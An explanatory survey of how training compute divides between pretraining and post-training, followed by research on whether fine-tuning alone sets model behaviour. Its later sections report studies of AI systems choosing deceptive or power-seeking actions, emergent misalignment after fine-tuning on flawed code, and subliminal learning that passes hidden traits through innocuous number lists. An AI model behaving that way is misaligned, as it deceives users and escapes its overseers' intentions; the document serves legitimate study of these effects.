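Researchers can retrain a small model from scratch many times, changing one stage at a time, but this is rarely affordable for the largest systems. Most developers also publish little about how they divide their computation between stages. The best-documented exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the cost of each stage for several models built on the same base.

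### DeepSeek's accounts

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its costs in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip, here Nvidia's H800, running for an hour. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, do the same for two reasoning models trained from V3's base:

| Model and stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
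|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Post-training made up less than 0.2% of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. The two reasoning models built on it added about 5% to that cost.

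To make R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model, without showing it any worked solutions first. A short template told the model to reason before answering, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. On AIME 2024, the American mathematics competition, first-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure in the first version of the paper.)

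AIME 2024 took place before the July 2024 cut-off of V3's training text, so that text could include its questions. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions, but its filter could not catch paraphrases. However, R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of its ability.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The finished R1 therefore went through four stages, and Guo and colleagues tested the model after each one:

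| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions | Chat answers preferred by a judge | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 17.8 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 28.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
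| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 30.1 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but hardly changed how well the model followed format instructions. The last stage had the largest effect on the judge's preferences. After all four stages, R1 scored no higher than R1-Zero on rare facts, as one would expect if such knowledge comes from pretraining.

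For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on new examples, including about 600,000 correct solutions written by the second-stage model. The full set was about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount used in pretraining, yet the base model trained on it did slightly better in mathematics than the second-stage model. Once a model had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning, a fairly small amount of text was enough to teach the base model to do the same.

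The published costs cover the official training runs but not the earlier research and trial runs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. V3's post-training also used solutions from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training cannot include the training of that model. The pretraining figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from general scaling formulas that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total of 2.8 million.

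Olmo 3, the other openly documented case, shows why post-training can take up more of a project than its final runs suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-weight model at $2.75 million, or about 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days because the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which used about 37,000 chip-hours, or nearly 3% of the total.

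### A cheap stage with a large gain

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as training its base model and multiplied the AIME score by five. People can cite this result for or against the view that capabilities come mainly from pretraining.

The low price makes sense if the model gained its abilities in pretraining and post-training only had to bring them out. Guo and colleagues partly take this view, writing that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". V3's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have picked up some reasoning from them, although DeepSeek says it did not add these pages on purpose.

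Post-training would explain the size of the gain, since 62 of the 78 points appeared during reinforcement learning. Spending the same money on pretraining would have achieved very little. On the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, 3.6% more computation lowers the avoidable part of the loss by only about 0.3%.

These two arguments are compatible because they use different baselines. The first compares R1-Zero with a model that had no pretraining, and the second compares it with a model that had the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning. The amount of compute each stage took doesn't settle either comparison, but it helps a developer decide where to use the next GPU-hour. For DeepSeek in early 2025, the best choice was clearly reinforcement learning.

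A better test is to apply similar post-training to different base models. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on a programming model from the software company Cursor, reports that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that DeepSeek's smaller models did better when trained to imitate R1's solutions than when trained with the same reinforcement learning as R1. The gains from post-training therefore depend on the quality of pretraining.

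### How post-training grew

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training for most language models. That changed around September 2024, when developers learned to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Tripling post-training computation then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining computation, and it took far less additional computation because post-training had started so small.

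Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining computation tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer using these methods could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

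GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because applying new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, time and suitable training problems, and OpenAI's competitors were catching up. The comparison covers only the final training runs, while OpenAI's total spending on research computation was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

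This advantage could not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the computation used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining computation, post-training would match pretraining in eight months. The next tenfold increase would then multiply total training computation by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

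Developers have shifted effort toward post-training at different speeds. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computation to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was still at about 5%. Neither company has published figures to check these analysts' estimates against. If they are roughly right, Google stayed competitive with a much more traditional division of effort than OpenAI's.

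### One base, many models

Another way to judge post-training is to see how far a developer can get without replacing the base model. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI went from a model that struggled with competition mathematics to some of the strongest systems in the world in 18 months, without a new round of pretraining.

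OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this claim. Epoch AI also describes a modest base with much more post-training, but that description would fit a new base of similar size equally well. Even if the claim is true, reinforcement learning may not have produced all the gains. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI feeds data from its various projects back into mid-training, which could explain part of the improvement.

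Cursor provides firmer evidence because it has described its own models. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor says it took the pretrained model behind Composer 1 and scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20. Post-training used more computation than pretraining the base model did. Cursor reports that, on its internal programming tests, the model kept improving as training continued, with the largest gains on difficult tasks.

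Cursor stated this directly, but nobody outside the company can check the comparison because Cursor did not name the base model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, followed the launch of the first Composer and found one of its researchers evasive about which base it used. A small base model takes little compute to pretrain, so post-training can use more compute than pretraining did without being very large by the standards of the leading laboratories.

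Cursor built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, as its Chinese developer Moonshot confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor first continued pretraining the model on text that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in a close copy of its own programming environment. Composer 2.5 reused the same Kimi checkpoint and, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, ranked third on an independent index of programming agents. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that Cursor attributed about 85% of the model's total computation to Cursor's own training in a launch graphic. This second-hand figure combines continued pretraining with reinforcement learning.

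These shares also depend on who paid for the pretraining. A company that downloads a free base model spends almost all of its own budget on later stages, no matter how much the finished model's capabilities depend on the base. Cursor seems to think a better base is worth paying for, since it has announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

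### Thinking time

A reasoning model's score also depends on how much it writes before it answers. This computation happens when someone uses the model, so training budgets don't include it. R1-Zero's gain reflects both training and longer output, because its answers became much longer as its accuracy rose.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to separate them. Let B(n) be the base model's score when its answers average n tokens, and R(n) the reasoning model's score at the same length. If the base model normally uses n₀ tokens and the reasoning model can use up to n₁, the total gain is

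R(n₁) − B(n₀) = [R(n₀) − B(n₀)] + [R(n₁) − R(n₀)]

The first bracket is the improvement at equal length, and the second is the improvement from longer answers. The reasoning model's scores rise in a nearly straight line when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. Ord extended this line back to the length of the base model's answers to estimate R(n₀). He used benchmark results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that its base was the version of Sonnet 3.5 released in October 2024:

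| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 28 points on MATH required answers up to 30 times as long. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that training and longer thinking each contributed about half. They compared the base model with Sonnet 3.7 with its separate thinking switched off. Sonnet's answers were still about twice as long as the base model's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

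Ord's percentages assume a particular base model for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If the base was better than assumed, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain at equal length. The percentages also assume a straight line, which is only an approximation because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A curve that flattens near those limits would make the split on the competition problems less extreme, but longer answers would still account for most of the gain.

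The main objection is that a model has to learn to use a long answer. Guo and colleagues did not reward R1-Zero for length, yet its answers grew steadily longer during training. Words that often mark a check or a change of mind, such as "mistake", "however" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. When DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. The extra room helped a great deal, but training had already taught the model to use it. Gandhi and colleagues found that length alone is not enough, since placeholder text of the right length did not help their Llama model.

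How the gain is divided between training and answer length again depends on which change is counted first. Ord's method counts training first, which attributes 6 points to training and 28 to length. If the base model would gain nothing on MATH from answers 30 times as long, counting length first would attribute 0 points to length and all 34 to training. Choosing between these accounts would require the base model's score with very long answers, which Ord's data do not include. Longer answers alone may add some points, since base models can make good use of extra computation in other ways, such as repeatedly rewriting an answer or making many attempts.

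Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches models to use longer answers. His split is most useful for understanding cost, because a developer pays for training once, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much every time someone asks a question.

Training can also shorten a model's reasoning. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to respond quickly to easy problems and keep working on hard ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of programming tasks while using a third as many tokens. Longer answers may therefore account for a smaller share of the gains in newer models than Ord found in 2025.

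### What is known about the models of 2026

Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 appears to have been right. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI produced both the prediction and the estimate, so the check is not fully independent. Such figures combine pretraining and fine-tuning, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, so they cannot show how much of the increase went to each.

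OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests a new base model, but it gives no proportions. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning it runs some layers more than once. Such a change in architecture would normally require new pretraining, but this evidence is indirect.

The size of the step depends on the test:

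| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, at launch | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), OpenAI's own test | 65.7% in about 75 minutes per task | 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task |

The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Such tests can no longer measure how much better the new model is, because its scores are close to the maximum. In general use, much of the improvement was in speed and the number of tokens used. These results don't isolate the effect of a new base model, because post-training changed too, and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.6 Sol already had a newer base than GPT-4o.

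Other developers' results are no easier to attribute. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch index in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This increase could come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking, and the score alone does not show which.

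OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how they divided training computation between stages for any of these models. They also say little about which models share a base, how much text each stage used, or how often they repeated a stage before keeping the result. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of even their total training computation. Financial disclosures help only a little. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but does not divide it by training stage.

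Even a full breakdown of the final training runs would cover only a small part of the effort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The companies do not disclose how much of that work was for pretraining and how much was for post-training.

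## Is behaviour set only by fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models can do. The second half of the common claim is that fine-tuning sets how they behave, including their manner, what they refuse and the character they present. If pretraining did not affect behaviour, developers could pretrain on whatever text made a model most capable and shape its behaviour in the later stages.

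### Changing an assistant's manner

Developers can make very different assistants from one model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ordinary version was trained to refuse harmful requests. For the "helpful-only" version, OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data and then trained the model to answer every request.

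Such changes can also be easy to make. Lin and colleagues got base models to respond like assistants with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and Gröger and colleagues made models talk like pirates with one trained vector per layer. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that harmful fine-tuning had made malicious and restored its normal behaviour with 200 harmless examples. These results show that fine-tuning can change behaviour easily, but they don't show how much of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining when fine-tuning does not override it.

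### Text about AI in the pretraining data

The web contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn to associate AI with such conduct, and then behave that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training text. The first model received ordinary text. For the second, they removed text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and misbehaved (third model) or acted well (fourth model).

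Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (here, deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise contrary to what the developers want). The synthetic text included about 2,800 documents on similar situations for each of 2,671 questions, and none for the other 1,503. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action. In the tests after post-training, the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

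| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The effect extended to the unmatched questions and was still large after post-training. General ability fell only slightly, by 2 to 4 points on average over seven benchmarks.

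The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. Choosing at random gives 50%, so the first model's 44.7% may partly reflect random choices. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick answers by position. Since each question's answers appeared in both orders, this tendency pulls the score towards 50%.

The third model began as the most misaligned of the four, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Timing seems to matter, because the reversal disappeared when they added the same kind of documents about misbehaving AI only late in training. A model trained on them only in mid-training chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and 42% after. For a model trained on them only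 in a final billion tokens, the figures were 74% and 43%. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, without any safety training.

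On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On chat tests of deception, harmful advice, blackmail and other behaviour, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third. The copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better on one of these tests than the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI, but worse on blackmail. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

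Both studies found that such documents change answers to closely related questions, and that training on documents about bad conduct does not always make the final model worse. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the concept of misbehaviour more prominent in the model, which could help reinforcement learning to discourage it. The studies differ on how broad and lasting the effect is, but their results do not directly contradict each other, because Tice and colleagues tested neither agents nor reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with about 5.5 billion for the models in the table.

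Other documents may work better. Anthropic reports that its models behaved better after training on documents about the constitution it wrote for Claude, or on stories about admirable AIs, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. In earlier, smaller trials by Tice and colleagues, stories were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily fine-tuning can override the effect of mid-training. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading ships to routes. They mid-trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and a second copy on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter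 and profit always favoured the same ship, so the examples did not show which motive to follow. When the two later conflicted, each copy usually followed the motive from its mid-training. The first followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the rules. After this change, the first copy followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A small share of the examples can therefore determine how a model acts, even while it retains what it learned about good conduct and recommends it.

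### A narrow lesson with broad results

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its examples never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites their rates of malicious answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

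Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models on wrong answers in several other fields, and when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. It also occurred in the helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause.

One explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character the model already knows. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes this view as the persona selection model. A model that predicts text from millions of authors learns to represent many kinds of people, and post-training brings one of them forward as the assistant. Each training answer is then evidence about who is speaking:

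P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) · P(answers | character)

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely to write each flawed answer. After four flawed answers, the odds are 10 to 1 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious character also behaves badly outside programming. If a teacher had asked for the flaws, a careful assistant would write them too, so the answers would not change the odds. Gradient descent may not follow this rule exactly, but the rule accounts for the result with the security course.

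### Evidence for a learned character, and against it

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal vectors into many separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and found several features that corresponded to misaligned characters. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

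In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for passages that strongly activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests the models learned the characters from such text. However, the models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a substitute corpus. Fine-tuning on the documents also did not reliably make models misaligned.

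Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-weight Qwen model the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal vectors differed. When he blocked the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so it may have prevented much of the learning and not just its spread. The model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the structure came from pretraining.

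*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a general evil character. The researchers used the original model's internal vectors to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Models prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Putting the same content in a different format also reduced the misalignment rate by about half on average, which is hard to explain if only character matters.

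These results are good evidence against the idea that a single change makes a model evil in every situation. They explain less well why training on wrong answers about one subject leads to malice on another, since distance from the training examples predicts where behaviour changes but not whether it becomes malicious. A model could also adopt a malicious character mainly in situations that resemble the examples, which would fit both accounts.

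*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Nadaf also considers whether the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because weights that serve the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. The starting weights are important in all these accounts. In keeping with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from internal vectors recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, even from those of the pretrained model.

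### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The role of the starting weights is clearest in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A prompt tells a "teacher" model to love cats, the teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention animals.

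The effect is much stronger when the model that generates the data and the model trained on it start from the same weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated one million number sequences. After training on these sequences, another copy of that model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent.

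Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about gradients. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

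Δ_student = η · JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · Δ_student = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher gained its trait through a small gradient step, the student's first step moves the student towards the same trait, unless the teacher's outputs are unaffected by the change.

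Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero. Its number output is w₁ + w₂, and its love of cats is measured by w₁. The teacher raises w₁ to 1, so its number output becomes 1. A student trained only to match that output changes both weights equally, ending with each at 0.5. Its number output is now correct, but its love of cats has also risen to 0.5. In a different network with the same number output but with love of cats measured by w₁ − w₂, the same training would leave the trait at zero.

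The argument covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small digit-recognition network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student learned only to match its teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it went on to recognise 55% of real digits. At about 78% of the steps, its update pointed towards better digit recognition, though on average only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of the update from those steps, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, though the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

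Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary for a student language model to pick up its teacher's preferences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students, each with 160 million weights, on number sequences, and counted those that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did. Of the students that started from the same model as the teacher, 97% did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. When students learned instead from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage.

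The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and usually weakened when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. However, Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of their small model.

The gradient depends on the weights as well as the data, so training on the same lists of numbers can make one model love cats and teach another almost nothing. Reading the data would not reveal this difference. General statements about what a model learns from a fine-tuning set are therefore limited, because part of the set's effect comes from associations that earlier training left in the weights.

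### Where capability and behaviour overlap

Abilities can pass between models in the same way as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting the letters in words. In the best version, its accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from another model family did not improve. Gradient descent has no mechanism that separates changes in skill from changes in manner.

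The distinction still works well for some traits. The helpful-only GPT-4o and the ordinary version differ in what they are willing to do, and the ship-dispatching model could state its charter but rarely followed it. The distinction works less well when developers filter a subject out of pretraining, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a harmful act cannot perform it.

Checking one's own work is a behaviour, a tendency to reread an answer and look for mistakes, but it is also part of a capability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. If it checks every step and corrects half its mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task 60% of the time. Fine-tuning that only made the model check more often would raise its score by 24 percentage points without adding any knowledge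 about the task.

A test with a stated token budget can partly show whether a model lacks the capability to check its work or only the habit. If a prompt that asks for checks raises the score to 60%, the model already had the capability and lacked only the habit. If it checks when asked but cannot find its mistakes, it lacks the capability too. The result depends on the budget because checking takes extra tokens, and a model with no room for them gains nothing from the habit.

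Even this test measures a model at only one moment. Gandhi and colleagues taught a Llama model to check its results and abandon failing approaches, and reinforcement learning then improved it far more than it had before the teaching. So a difference in behaviour between two models can become a difference in capability after further training.
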